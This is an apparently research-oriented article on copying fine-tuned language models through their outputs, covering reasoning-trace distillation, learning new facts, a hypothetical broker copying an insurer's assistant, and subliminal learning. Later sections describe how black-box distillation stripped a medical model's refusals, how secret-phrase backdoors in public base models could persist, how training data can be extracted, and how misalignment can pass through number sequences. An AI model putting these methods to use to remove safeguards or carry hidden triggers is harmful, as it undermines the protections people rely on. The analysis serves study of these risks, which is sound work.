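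The "before" scores are all for the same untouched model, but they differ by up to 10 percentage points on AIME and 9 on MATH500. Laboratories use different prompts, sampling settings and methods of extracting answers. Muennighoff and colleagues found that even repeated runs with the same settings could give different results, because a tiny numerical difference can change one token thousands of tokens into a trace and lead to a different answer. AIME 2024 also has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points, and a score of 50% has a standard error of about 9 points. The improvement in every row is real, but the ranking of the rows is unreliable.

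The s1 model can score higher than the table shows. When the model is about to end its reasoning trace, the software can block the token that ends it and insert the word "Wait", which makes the model continue. Doing this four times per problem raised its AIME score from 50.0% to 56.7%, a gain of two problems. The table omits this result because the method needs no further data from Gemini.

The number of training examples can be much smaller than the number of queries. At the earlier price of $5 per million output tokens, the 4.7 million tokens in s1's final set would cost about $24. But the researchers chose those examples partly by the length of Gemini's traces, so they had to collect all 59,029 traces first. At an average of 3,600 tokens per trace, that comes to about 212 million tokens, or $1,060. An imitator could save more than half of this by sending the target only the questions that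 the public base can't already solve.

### Traces that people wrote or chose

In s1, a model wrote every trace, and people only set the rules for choosing among them. LIMO is harder to interpret as an experiment in copying because it had no single target model. Ye and colleagues started with tens of millions of problems and kept those that even strong reasoning models usually got wrong. They collected official solutions, solutions by human experts, and answers from DeepSeek-R1, one of its distilled models and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct itself. Then they studied the correct ones together and kept those with clear organization, careful explanation and frequent checking. The result shows how little data is needed when the solutions are good.

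They also sorted solutions to 500 of the problems into five quality levels, regardless of who wrote them. A copy trained on the best level beat one trained on the worst by about 15 points on AIME 2024 and 12 on MATH500. Because each level could include both human and machine solutions, this comparison doesn't show whether people or models write better traces.

In a separate test in the same paper, Ye and colleagues used only DeepSeek-R1 to generate traces. They had it solve three sets of 500 problems, one easy, one harder and one from past AIME exams, and trained a cross-base copy on each set of solutions. The copy trained on past AIME problems scored 51.5% on AIME 2024, about 16 points more than the weakest copy. Five hundred traces from one model were therefore enough to produce most of LIMO's improvement when the problems were hard.

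Training on ordinary worked solutions can make a model worse at math, even when there are many of them. When Ye and colleagues trained the same Qwen model on 100,000 examples from NuminaMath, a public collection, its AIME score fell from 16.5% to 6.5%. They attribute the drop to poor selection of examples. The form of the solutions is at least as likely a cause, because Li and colleagues saw a similar drop with a much smaller NuminaMath set. Training on its short solutions lowered the model's MATH500 score from 84.8% to 70.4%, while training on 4,618 long traces from QwQ raised it to 89.2%.

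Short solutions can lack the backtracking that a long trace would normally include after a contradiction, as in one that Li and colleagues print in full. The problem is to count the integers for which a certain square root is a real number. The solution derives two conditions and states that they contradict each other, but then drops one and gives the answer as 100. The correct count is 901.

### QwQ and its copies

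The model card for Qwen's *QwQ-32B-Preview* lists Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct as its base model, and NovaSky started from the same model to train Sky-T1. Qwen has not disclosed how it trained QwQ, so the card is the main evidence of which base it used. If the card is right, Sky-T1 is the closest published case to the broker's plan among models that write long answers.

NovaSky tested the base, the copy and the target under the same conditions, so it is possible to compute what share of the gap between the base and the target the copy closed.

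| Test | Base | Copy | Target | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 76.2% | 82.4% | 85.4% | 67% |
| AIME 2024 | 16.7% | 43.3% | 50.0% | 80% |
| LiveCodeBench, easy | 84.6% | 86.3% | 90.7% | 28% |
| LiveCodeBench, medium | 40.8% | 56.8% | 56.3% | 103% |
| LiveCodeBench, hard | 9.8% | 17.9% | 17.1% | 111% |
| GPQA Diamond | 45.5% | 56.8% | 52.5% | 161% |

LiveCodeBench contains programming problems, and GPQA Diamond contains 198 difficult science questions. Summed over the six rows, the copy gained 69.9 points over the base and the target gained 78.4, so the copy closed 89% of the gap. The percentages for individual rows are much less reliable. On GPQA, for example, the target leads the base by only 7 points, and each score has a standard error of about 3.5 points from chance alone.

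NovaSky improved QwQ's outputs before training the copy on them. It checked the answers against known solutions and discarded the wrong ones, and GPT-4o-mini then rewrote the traces into a uniform format. The reformatting may matter most for programming. On one set of problems, a program that looked for QwQ's code in the last code block scored about 25% of its answers as correct before reformatting and over 90% after. A copy that learns the uniform format can therefore outscore QwQ on a test without being better at programming.

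Li and colleagues' copies of QwQ provide a second estimate. Their tests include OlympiadBench and LiveCodeBench, which give less erratic scores than AIME's 30 problems.

| | OlympiadBench | LiveCodeBench | Gap closed on the two together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 47.6% | 48.9% | – |
| Target (QwQ) | 58.1% | 59.1% | – |
| 7,000 traces, all weights | 57.3% | 57.5% | 88% |
| 7,000 traces, LoRA | 57.2% | 56.6% | 84% |
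| 17,000 traces, all weights | 56.7% | 57.9% | 87% |
| 17,000 traces, LoRA | 56.0% | 56.2% | 76% |

The extra 10,000 traces made no visible difference. In this experiment, QwQ scored 33.3% on AIME 2024. Three of the four copies matched that score and the fourth beat it. QwQ scored 50.0% in NovaSky's tests, so taking the base's score from one source and the target's from another would be misleading. Sky-T1's 43.3% closes 80% of the gap between the base and QwQ by NovaSky's figures, and 160% by Li and colleagues'.

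On the same data, a rank-64 adapter did almost as well as training every weight, trailing by at most 1.7 points in this table and by 1.2 on MATH500. Li and colleagues contrast this with Ghosh and colleagues' finding that adapters learn little more than openings and stylistic words. Reasoning of this kind seems to need only a compact change to the weights.

The copies closed most of the accuracy gap with QwQ but did not behave like it in general. The training QwQ received from its owner had damaged other abilities. On a test of following instructions, the base scored 78.7%, QwQ 42.5% and the fully trained copy with 17,000 traces 75.8%. On school mathematics in several languages, they scored 42.3%, 19.1% and 33.0%. The training prompts covered mathematics and programming, so they did little to teach the copy QwQ's weaknesses on other tasks. These experiments measure only accuracy, so they can't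 show whether copies make the same mistakes as their targets.

A copy can do well without sharing its teacher's base. Li and colleagues' cross-base copy, trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces, beat the same-base copy of equal size, trained on QwQ's traces, on four of five tests, including AIME 2024 (56.7% against 33.3%). DeepSeek-R1 is also much stronger than QwQ, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sharing a base.

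### Damaging the traces on purpose

Li and colleagues then asked which part of a trace a model learns from. They took 4,618 correct traces from QwQ, damaged them in various ways, and trained a same-base copy on each version. Some changes affected the content of the steps, such as their numbers, and others affected the structure. For the structural changes, another model divided each trace into steps wherever the reasoning changed direction, and a program shuffled the steps, deleted them, or replaced them with steps from other problems. The written solution after the trace stayed intact.

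The table gives the average score on MATH500, AIME 2024, AMC 2023 (an easier competition with 40 problems) and OlympiadBench. The last column shows how much of the improvement from undamaged traces remained.

| Training traces | Average | Share of the gain kept |
|---|---|---|
| None (the untouched base) | 54.2% | – |
| Undamaged | 66.3% | 100% |
| Only traces with a wrong final answer | 63.1% | 73% |
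| 50% of digits random | 64.2% | 83% |
| 70% of digits random | 62.0% | 64% |
| All digits random | 2.7% | Collapse |
| All sentences with words like "wait" removed | 63.0% | 72% |
| A third of steps shuffled | 62.3% | 67% |
| Two thirds of steps shuffled | 57.2% | 25% |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1% | 16% |
| All steps deleted | 49.5% | −38% |
| All steps replaced with others | 44.5% | −79% |

(The paper's own table gives the base an average of 56.7%, but its four scores average 54.2%.)

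Li and colleagues conclude that the structure of a trace matters and the content of its individual steps hardly does. Their claim about structure is well supported. Traces with all their steps in random order still taught the copy to write at length and use phrases typical of reasoning. More than 92% of its responses began with a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", although there was nothing yet to reconsider. A copy trained on traces with two thirds of their steps missing used such words 45 times as often as the base model and wrote nine times as much, but was no more accurate. Both copies learned the style of reasoning without the benefit, much like the ChatGPT copies of 2023, so length and vocabulary are poor evidence that reasoning has transferred.

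The content of the traces has some effect, since training only on wrong answers reduced the gain by about a quarter. That figure is uncertain because differences of three or four points can arise by chance. For example, removing 20% of the "wait" sentences gave an average of 62.3%, while removing 50% gave 65.9%.

Random digits are also a gentler kind of damage than they appear. Suppose a share $c$ of digits is replaced with random ones from 0 to 9. The correct digit then appears with probability

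$$1 - c + \frac{c}{10} = 1 - 0.9c,$$

and each wrong digit with probability $c/10$. At $c = 0.7$ these are 37% and 7%. A copy that fits the damaged traces perfectly and writes its most probable digit each time would still calculate correctly. Only at $c = 1$ do all ten digits become equally likely, and that is where the score collapsed. This is an inference from the design, but it fits the results, and it means that the experiment mostly shows that noise in the content averages out. Content that is wrong in the same way every time could do more harm.

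Mathematics is also an unusually easy subject for this test, because the base model can already calculate that 80 ÷ 4 is 20, whatever a damaged trace contains. But it has to learn from the traces that the insurer refers water claims above $5,000. If the broker's traces gave a different random limit each time, the copy might learn to compare a claim with a limit, but it couldn't learn the correct limit.

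### A thousand traces or 800,000

DeepSeek used far more data for its own distilled models, training several Qwen and Llama models on 800,000 examples, again by ordinary fine-tuning. According to DeepSeek's results, which Muennighoff and colleagues list beside their own, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen version scored 72.6% on AIME 2024, 94.3% on MATH500 and 62.1% on GPQA Diamond. The s1.1 model, trained on 1,000 examples, scored 56.7%, 94.4% and 60.6% on the same tests.

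So the larger set gave no advantage on MATH500, little on GPQA and perhaps a good deal on AIME. But a later table in the same paper lists DeepSeek's model at 58.3% on AIME 2024, which would reduce its lead from 16 points to less than 2. On the 2025 exam, which took place after Qwen2.5 was released, DeepSeek's model scored 49.6% and s1.1 scored 50.0%. The LIMO model scored 44.6%, according to GAIR-NLP's *LIMO* page.

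On the 2025 exam, s1 scored 26.7% after training on Gemini's traces, and the newer s1.1 scored 50.0% after training on DeepSeek-R1's traces for the same 1,000 questions. Traces from Claude 3.7 did worse than R1's. The choice of target can thus matter more than the number of examples. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), which deals with evaluation and reproducibility, describes s1.1 models in several sizes and uses the 32-billion-parameter one as its main reference.

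Returns diminish quickly in experiments that vary only the amount of data. Li and colleagues used 16,000 traces from DeepSeek-R1 to raise the average score of a copy built on a different base model from 54.2% to 69.4%, and the copy improved more slowly from there up to 64,000 traces. Muennighoff and colleagues scored 53.3% on AIME 2024 when they trained on their full set of 59,000 examples and 50.0% when they trained on 1,000 chosen ones, with a 95% interval for the difference from −13 to +20 points. Training on 1,000 random examples gave 36.7%, and training on 1,000 chosen only for variety gave 26.7%, no better than the model before fine-tuning.

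### Drawing out ability or adding it

A thousand examples can't teach a model much mathematics. Muennighoff and colleagues therefore suggest that fine-tuning only activates an ability the base model already has, in line with the superficial alignment hypothesis. Ye and colleagues agree, and add that the examples must show the base model how to use a long trace.

Several results indicate that the base model already has much of the mathematics before it is trained on the traces. Only 53.6% of the traces in s1 were correct, by the researchers' own grading, and Li and colleagues got most of the usual gain from traces that all ended in wrong answers. A copy can't learn correct mathematics from those. Ye and colleagues also trained an older model, Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, on their 817 examples. It has the same architecture and size as the newer Qwen, but its pretraining included less good mathematical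 data. It reached only 10.0% on AIME 2024, against 57.1% for the newer model. They don't give the older model's score before training, so the result doesn't show how much it gained.

Another way to look for hidden ability is to give the base many attempts. If it solves a problem with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1 - (1-p)^k.$$

A base model that solves a problem in one of ten attempts on average has a 57% chance of solving it at least once in eight attempts. Li and colleagues sampled up to 128 answers per problem from several models before fine-tuning and counted a problem as solved if any answer was right. With one attempt per problem, the fine-tuned copies did about as well as the original models did with 2 to 16 attempts. Models that gained little from extra attempts also gained little from training on the traces. Llama-3.1-8B, for example,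 solved fewer than 10% of the OlympiadBench problems in eight attempts, and training on traces barely helped it.

This measure depends on someone being able to pick out the right answer, which the base often can't do. Muennighoff and colleagues sampled 64 answers per problem from the original Qwen model and took the most common one, but this still did worse than s1. The traces seem to have taught the copy to find and keep good answers that the base would have produced only occasionally. Whether that counts as a new ability depends partly on how the term is defined, but the user gets right answers more often than from the base alone.

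*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives evidence that distillation can do more than draw out what a base model can already do. The paper compares models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model when its own attempts reach correct answers, with their base models. The trained models solved more problems when each model had one attempt per problem, but the base models solved more when both had many. A 7-billion-parameter cross-base copy distilled from DeepSeek-R1 stayed ahead of its base however many attempts both were allowed. On this measure, reinforcement learning had mainly made existing solutions more likely, while distillation had added new ones.

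Critics have challenged the first of these findings more than the second. *ProRL* (2025) reports that much longer reinforcement learning produced solutions that the base model never found. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) objects to the measure, because a base model given many attempts gets credit for right answers reached by bad reasoning. The objection has some merit on AIME, where 128 random guesses between 0 and 999 would include the right answer 12% of the time. But if lucky guesses inflate the base model's score, the distilled model's lead over it is more impressive.

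The two sets of findings are compatible if the effect depends on the amount of data. The distilled model that Yue and colleagues tested was trained on DeepSeek's 800,000 examples, while the evidence that training draws out existing ability comes from sets of about a thousand. A small set could teach a model to use what it already knows, and a large one could also teach it new methods. A direct test would train the same base on 1,000, 10,000 and 800,000 traces from one target and find how many the copy needs before it solves problems that the base never does.

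Smaller models can apparently learn this kind of reasoning, but a few thousand traces may be too few. *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (2025) found that models with up to about 3 billion parameters did not benefit consistently from long traces and often learned more from shorter ones or from weaker teachers. NovaSky had only modest success with 7 and 14 billion parameters. A 14-billion-parameter programming model rose from 42.6% to 46.3% on LiveCodeBench, and the smaller copies often repeated themselves. But DeepSeek's distilled 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, trained on 800,000 examples, scored 48.0% on AIME 2025, close to the 32-billion-parameter version.

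The broker's base has only 8 billion parameters, so s1 and LIMO give an optimistic estimate of how many traces it would need for competition mathematics. But the insurer has already taught the same base to handle claims with a few thousand examples, and the broker can collect more than that if the assistant shows its reasoning.

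## Copying specialist knowledge and refusal behavior

Training on reasoning traces works well in mathematics partly because the base model's original training already covered most of the mathematics. That training did not cover the insurer's internal rules. Distinguishing between a manner of answering, a skill, and facts absent from the base model helps predict how much of a customization a copy will pick up.

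| What the insurer's assistant learned | Kind | What the broker's stored letters must contain |
|---|---|---|
| To open each letter with the decision | Manner | Almost any letters |
| To tell a slow leak from a burst pipe | Skill | Decisions on many kinds of leak |
| To refer water claims above $5,000 | Fact | Water claims just below and just above the limit |
| Which repair firm to use in each town | Fact | A letter naming the firm for that town |
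| To add a fraud score to a log that customers can't see | Fact | No letter is enough |

The fine-tuned model's style transfers quickly because every output shows it. A skill learned from some examples carries over to new cases, especially if the base model already has most of it. But an arbitrary fact transfers only if the outputs state or imply it.

Suppose two insurers run identical assistants, except that one refers every shop claim that arrives on a Friday. If the broker sends no such claim, both assistants return the same letters. The same training on those letters produces the same copy, which can't match both assistants on Friday shop claims. A better loss or a larger adapter wouldn't fix this.

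However, letters can imply more than they state. As described earlier, the decisions on two claims that differ only in their amount can reveal where a limit lies. The base model's knowledge can also fill gaps. For example, if a letter says a reply will come "within the legal deadline", a base model that has learned the law can supply the number of days, though it can't supply the name of a plumber in the same way.

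### Copying one skill at a time

Some of the earlier evidence on copying narrow skills comes from programming. In *On Extracting Specialized Code Abilities from Large Language Models*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) copied three abilities of OpenAI's text-davinci-003: writing short programs from descriptions (using 2,000 queries), translating Java into C# (10,000) and summarizing code (8,000). The copies started from the public models CodeT5 (220 million parameters) and CodeBERT (125 million), not from the target's own base model. The target was also a general model rather than a customized one.

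For comparison, they trained the same starting models on public answers to the same questions. The table gives the results for CodeT5. The scores range from 0 to 100 and measure overlap with reference answers and, for programs, similarity in structure.

| Task | Target | Untouched CodeT5 | Trained on public answers | Copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing programs | 27.51 | 1.40 | 11.53 | 24.84 |
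| Java to C# | 69.15 | 4.38 | 27.21 | 72.19 |
| Summarizing code | 12.90 | 3.84 | 17.25 | 17.72 |

The copy closed 90% of the gap between the untouched model and the target on program writing. Training on the public answers is a more demanding baseline than the untouched model because it also teaches the format of the task. Training on the target's answers worked far better than training on the public ones for writing and translating programs, but barely better for summaries. The copy outscored the target at summarizing because the target lost points for writing fuller summaries than the short reference ones.

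The translation result may also partly reflect the form of the copy's answers. The copy scored 72.19 when the prompts to the target included a few worked examples, and 36.31 when they didn't. The examples show the target what form the answer should take, and an answer in that form gets a higher overlap score whether or not the program runs.

*JudgeStealer* (2026) applies the same idea to a different narrow skill, a model's ability to judge other models' answers.

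Newer tests in specialist subjects come closer to measuring knowledge. In the cross-base MapSteal experiments described earlier, Li and colleagues also trained copies of other sizes. Training on about 500 answers raised the average medical score by 5.2 points for a 2-billion-parameter copy and by 2.5 for a 9-billion one. In cybersecurity, the 2-, 4- and 9-billion-parameter copies gained 2.9, 1.5 and 3.1 points.

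The largest gain was on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, where the smallest copy's score rose from 36.1% to 45.6%. Five hundred answers can contain only a few of the facts such an exam covers. The rival method QEDKS, which collected its own set of answers, raised the same score to 44.6%. Most of the gain therefore probably came from better use of medical knowledge the model already had.

### Learning facts or learning to assert them

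The broker's copy has to name repair firms that were not in its base model's training data. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when fine-tuning introduces new facts like these. They trained Google's PaLM 2-S base model on short factual questions with correct answers, and were not trying to copy another model.

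1. They asked the base each question with ten different sets of worked examples. Each time they took its most likely answer and 16 random samples.
2. They labeled a fact "unknown" if none of the 170 answers was correct, and "known" otherwise.
3. They built training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts.
4. They trained on each set for up to 50 passes and tested the model on new questions throughout.

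The model learned the known facts much faster than the unknown ones. Its accuracy on new questions usually peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the training data, when it had learned most of the known facts and few of the unknown ones. As it learned the rest, it got worse at questions it could previously answer. A model trained only on unknown facts correctly answered 95.6% of the questions the base model had always got right when it was at its peak accuracy, but 55.8% after 50 passes.

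A simple formula fits the results well ($R^2 = 0.86$):

$$\text{accuracy (\%)} = 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u,$$

where $k$ and $u$ are the shares of the training set made up of known and unknown facts that the model has learned so far. In a set that is half unknown, learning all the unknown facts raises $u$ from 0 to 0.5 and should cost about 4 points. The measured fall was from 43.0% to 38.8%.

The damage also spread to other kinds of question. For example, training the model on the locations of unfamiliar places made it worse at naming company founders. Gekhman and colleagues conclude that the model had learned to give answers that its own knowledge didn't support. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites evidence that newly learned names become more likely even in unrelated contexts, which may also contribute. A copy trained on 200 letters that name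 the same plumbing firm might recommend that firm in the wrong town.

So a copy can learn facts, but it probably starts asserting them before it gets them right. If the broker stops training early, the copy may confidently name the wrong firm, as in the earlier example. If training continues until it names the firms correctly, it may become less reliable on facts the base model had already learned. The size of this effect is uncertain for letters, because the experiment used one model, answers of a few words and far more passes through the training data than the one to three that imitators often use. Raghavendra and colleagues' experiment with news events, described earlier, also shows that fine-tuning can add a modest number of facts.

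A shared base should reduce the problem, because the only unfamiliar facts in the letters are those the owner added. With a different base, the copy may also lack facts that the target learned in pretraining. This is an inference, but a 2024 experiment by Lin and colleagues, described by Gekhman and colleagues, gives it some support. A model trained on answers written with the help of retrieved documents was less factual than one trained on answers from a pretrained model alone.

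The broker can also train the copy to answer "I don't know". Gekhman and colleagues took a training set in which half the facts were unknown to the model and replaced the answers to those questions with "I don't know". The trained model declined about 41% of the test questions. Wrong answers fell from 57% of all questions to 22%, while correct ones fell only from 43% to 36%. For a list of repair firms, an ordinary database is even better. The broker can extract the names from the stored letters, look up the right one for each new claim and put it in the copy's prompt.

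### Refusals in a copied medical model

Models also learn to refuse, and ordinary questions rarely call for a refusal. In *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*, Jahan and Sun (2025) sent 48,000 questions from public medical datasets to Meditron-7B, a medical language model. They trained a rank-8 LoRA adapter on 25,000 randomly chosen question-and-answer pairs, using LLaMA-3 8B, which is not Meditron-7B's base model. The attack cost an estimated $12.

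Jahan and Sun's results don't support the claim in their abstract that the copy achieved "strong fidelity" on harmless questions. They compared answers to new medical questions using BERTScore and the cosine similarity described earlier.

| Pair of models | BERTScore | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Copy and target | 0.416 | 0.348 |
| Untouched LLaMA-3 and target | 0.495 | 0.320 |
| Copy and untouched LLaMA-3 | 0.541 | 0.509 |

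Training made the model less like Meditron by BERTScore but slightly more like it by cosine similarity. In their discussion, Jahan and Sun give 0.541 as the copy's similarity to the target, but their table lists that figure as the similarity between the copy and the untouched model. They don't report accuracy on medical exams, so the experiment doesn't show that any medical skill transferred.

The change in safety behavior is much clearer. Jahan and Sun wrote 50 requests for harmful medical help and had a language model generate 5,000 more. LLaMA Guard, a separate classifier, labeled each reply as safe or unsafe.

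| | Target | Untouched LLaMA-3 | Copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered instead of refusing (50 requests) | 14% | 78% | 94% |
| Unsafe replies (50 requests) | 66% | 46% | 86% |
| Unsafe replies (5,000 requests) | 48.9% | 47.7% | 65.3% |

The copy was less safe than both other models on both sets of requests. But the refusal and safety results for the 50 requests are hard to reconcile. Meditron refused 86% of the requests, yet 66% of its replies counted as unsafe, so at least 52% must have counted as both refusals and unsafe. Some of these replies may have begun with a warning and then given the harmful information anyway, or the labels may be unreliable.

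The labels also suggest that what Jahan and Sun call a collapse of safety may be partly faithful copying of an unsafe target, Meditron. The copy gave 43 unsafe replies and Meditron gave 33, and their labels differed on exactly 10 requests, so the copy must have been unsafe on all 33 requests where Meditron was, plus 10 more. Applying the same arithmetic to the published disagreements with the untouched model shows that the copy became unsafe on 21 requests that LLaMA-3 had handled safely. Meditron was also unsafe on 13 of those 21.

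### Whether harmless training data explains the loss

Jahan and Sun blame the training data, which was meant to contain only successful answers to harmless questions. This could contribute. If every training example answers the question directly, nothing in the loss rewards a refusal, and a general tendency to answer will fit the data well.

However, most of the gap between the copy and Meditron comes from refusals the copy never learned. Out of 50 requests, Meditron refused 43, the original LLaMA-3 refused 11 and the copy refused 3. Training removed at most the few refusals that LLaMA-3 already had. The absence of refusals from the training data explains why the copy didn't learn Meditron's, but it doesn't establish why the copy became less safe than LLaMA-3.

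Separating the possible causes would require training LLaMA-3 on the same questions with answers from another source, such as the datasets' own answers. Comparing the drops in safety would show whether something specific to Meditron's answers contributed. Jahan and Sun varied the amount and type of data, but the answers always came from Meditron. Copies trained on 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 answers gave unsafe replies to 68%, 76% and 86% of the requests. The 1,000 answers came from a different mix of questions, so these figures don't isolate the effect of quantity either.

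Text-only access doesn't prevent an imitator from copying refusals, because refusals are text too. The broker could ask the insurer's assistant for legal advice in a few hundred ways and train on the replies, along with the assistant's answers to similar questions that it doesn't refuse. Without those answers, the copy might start refusing anything that mentions the law. *Let Them Steal* (2026) credits Liang and colleagues' LoRD method with preserving safety behavior as well as capability. However, cautions transferred less reliably than general meaning in Hasan's work, even though the training prompts included sensitive topics.

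If the insurer built its assistant on a public chat model that already declines dangerous requests, the broker can start from the same model, and the copy might begin with many of the right refusals. The Meditron experiment can't show how many of those refusals would remain after training on ordinary claims.

### Behavior that ordinary prompts never trigger

Medical exam questions don't reveal how a model handles dangerous requests, just as burst-pipe claims don't reveal the insurer's procedure for a collapsed mine shaft. Such rare procedures are hard to find by random sampling, as the earlier calculation on rare rules shows, but the broker can search for them systematically by going through lists of hazards, property types and policy exclusions. Other letters may also contain hints. For example, a letter about subsidence might mention that different terms apply in former mining areas, which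 the broker can then ask about.

A secret phrase leaves no such evidence. If the 12-character approval code from the earlier example consists of letters and digits, there are $36^{12} \approx 4.7 \times 10^{18}$ possible codes, so 20,000 random guesses would find it with a probability of about 4 in $10^{15}$. As with the two insurers, if the assistant otherwise behaves exactly as it would without the code, the copy can't learn the code from the assistant's letters, because they are the same whether or not the code exists. The copy would still match the assistant perfectly in a test on ordinary claims.

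Training a model to respond to a code may also slightly change its other answers. The next section covers whether traits can reach a copy through such changes.

Sharing a base also matters if the hidden behavior was already in the public base. Someone could publish a base model that responds to a secret phrase, and the insurer and the broker could both download it. The broker's copy would then have the behavior from the start, without learning it from any letters. Training on ordinary claims would not directly teach the copy to respond differently to a phrase that never appears in them. A copy built on a different base would avoid this particular risk.

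### Recovering the training data instead

Recovering the claims and letters that the insurer used for fine-tuning is a separate goal from copying the assistant's judgment. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) show how different the two tasks are in *Differentiation-Based Extraction of Proprietary Data from Fine-Tuned LLMs*. They fine-tuned all the weights of Llama-2-7B on a public set of instructions and answers, then gave it 10,000 of those instructions. It reproduced none of the original answers exactly, and its average BLEU score was only 0.146, where 1 is a perfect match.

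Yet the model had retained much of the text. When Li, Wu and colleagues gave it the true answer up to a given point, it picked the correct next token 83% of the time. At that rate, if errors were independent, a 100-token answer would be entirely correct only about once in 120 million attempts. One different word near the start can also change the rest of the answer. A letter that opens "We are pleased to confirm" instead of "Your claim is approved" may carry the same decision, which is enough for someone copying the model's behavior but not for someone trying to recover the original text.

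Their method, Differentiated Data Extraction, looks for the places where the answer may have gone in the wrong direction.

1. The attacker sends an instruction from the training data, or part of one, and records the probability of each token in the reply.
2. At tokens with a probability below 0.8, the attacker makes the model continue from its second choice, which produces up to ten alternative answers.
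3. The attacker generates answers from a public base model at the same points.
4. The attacker keeps the fine-tuned model's answer that is closest on average to the base model's answers, and the one that differs most from its own alternatives.

The method requires more access and knowledge than the broker has. The service must return token probabilities and let the attacker choose how an answer begins, and the attacker must already know part of each training pair. In the main tests, the researchers fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter models on 3,000 examples. With the complete instructions, the method achieved a BLEU score of 0.676 for programming, compared with 0.651 for repeated ordinary queries, and 0.445 for mathematics, compared with 0.390.

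Knowing the target's base made little difference in a smaller mathematics test, where the method scored 0.465 with the target's own base and 0.463 with Gemma-7B, compared with 0.387 for ordinary queries. These tests did not involve a copy of the target, so the result does not show how useful a shared base is for copying behavior.

Li, Wu and colleagues also tried the reverse task, inferring an instruction from its answer. This could in principle help someone find a secret phrase if they already knew the unusual response it produces. But the scores were much lower, at 0.433 for programming and 0.227 for mathematics, because many instructions can lead to the same answer.

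## Traits that pass through unrelated outputs

Fine-tuning a model to behave a certain way can also slightly shift its answers on unrelated subjects. A copy trained on those answers can pick up some of that behavior, even if no answer mentions it. Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues described this effect, called subliminal learning, in a 2025 preprint that *Nature* published in 2026. Their best-known experiment has four steps.

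1. A chat model receives a hidden instruction which tells it that it loves owls. This is the target.
2. The target continues lists of random three-digit numbers, and a program discards every reply that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. A copy starts from the same chat model, without the instruction, and trains on the remaining numbers.
4. The researchers ask the copy about its favorite animal and compare it with a control copy, which trained on numbers that the model wrote without the instruction.

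The copy acquired the target's preference for owls. Cloud and colleagues also saw subliminal learning when they fine-tuned the target to have the preference, and when the target wrote code or reasoning traces instead of numbers. Misalignment, a tendency to give harmful answers, also passed to the copy. The owl preference did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model, which has a different base.

The size of the effect varies a lot, even when the models share a base. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's models, but for only four animals in the public model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. When Nief, Fu and colleagues ran their own same-base tests with Qwen, a preference for wolves rose from 8.9% of answers to 20.8% with a rank-8 adapter and 50.4% with rank 32, while a preference for dolphins never transferred.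 Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026) tested five public models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*. Training on number sequences raised the probability of naming the target's animal by 3.0 percentage points on average, compared with 0.03 for controls.

Misalignment can transfer more strongly than that. In *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) gave a target model a malicious instruction and had it write number sequences. After ordinary fine-tuning on those sequences, a copy built from the same base model gave misaligned answers 29.55% of the time.

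### Why the first training step favors the target's trait

A short calculation explains why a shared starting point should help. Let $f(\theta)$ be the list of all the model's outputs on the imitator's prompts. Let $J$ be its Jacobian at the base weights $\theta_0$, the matrix that gives the rate at which each output changes with each weight. Write the target's weights as $\theta_0 + \varepsilon\Delta$, with $\varepsilon$ small. Then

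$$f(\theta_0 + \varepsilon\Delta) \approx f(\theta_0) + \varepsilon J\Delta.$$

Suppose the copy, with weights $\theta_0 + \varphi$, learns by minimizing half the squared difference between its outputs and the target's. At $\varphi = 0$ the gradient of this loss is

$$J^\top\big(f(\theta_0) - f(\theta_0 + \varepsilon\Delta)\big) \approx -\varepsilon J^\top J\Delta.$$

Gradient descent moves in the opposite direction, so with learning rate $\eta$ the first step is $\varphi_1 = \eta\varepsilon J^\top J\Delta$. Its inner product with the target's own change is

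$$\Delta^\top\varphi_1 = \eta\varepsilon\,\Delta^\top J^\top J\Delta = \eta\varepsilon\,\|J\Delta\|^2 \ge 0.$$

The first step therefore never points away from the target's change, whatever the prompts are about. The inner product is zero only if $J\Delta = 0$, meaning fine-tuning left the answers to these prompts unchanged, at least to first order. This is the case for the two insurers whose assistants write identical letters, so no trait can pass through those letters.

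The link to a trait is clearest if the owner's fine-tuning was a single gradient step. Suppose $\Delta = -\nabla\ell(\theta_0)$, where $\ell$ is a loss that falls as the model names owls more often. The copy's first step then changes $\ell$ by about $-\eta\varepsilon\|J\Delta\|^2$, so training the copy to match the target's numbers makes it name owls slightly more often.

A model with two weights, $u$ and $v$, shows how this works. Suppose its number output is $u$ and its owl score is $u + v$. Training it to like owls raises both weights by 0.1, so the number output rises by 0.1 and the owl score by 0.2. Training a copy of the original model to match the new number output raises only $u$, so the copy's owl score rises by 0.1, half the fine-tuned model's gain. In a model with a different base, the number output might be $u$ while the owl score is $v - u$. Matching the same change in the number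 output would then lower the owl score.

The calculation covers one small step, but real training takes thousands, and the Jacobian changes as the copy's weights change. The owner's fine-tuning is rarely a single step either. When the copy trains on sampled text with the usual log-probability loss, the same argument works on average, with the Fisher information matrix in place of $J^\top J$, but any one sampled answer can push the copy in any direction. Most training also uses the Adam optimizer, which rescales the step for each weight separately, and the rescaled step can have a negative inner product with $\Delta$. Even a positive inner product may be too small to change anything a user would notice.

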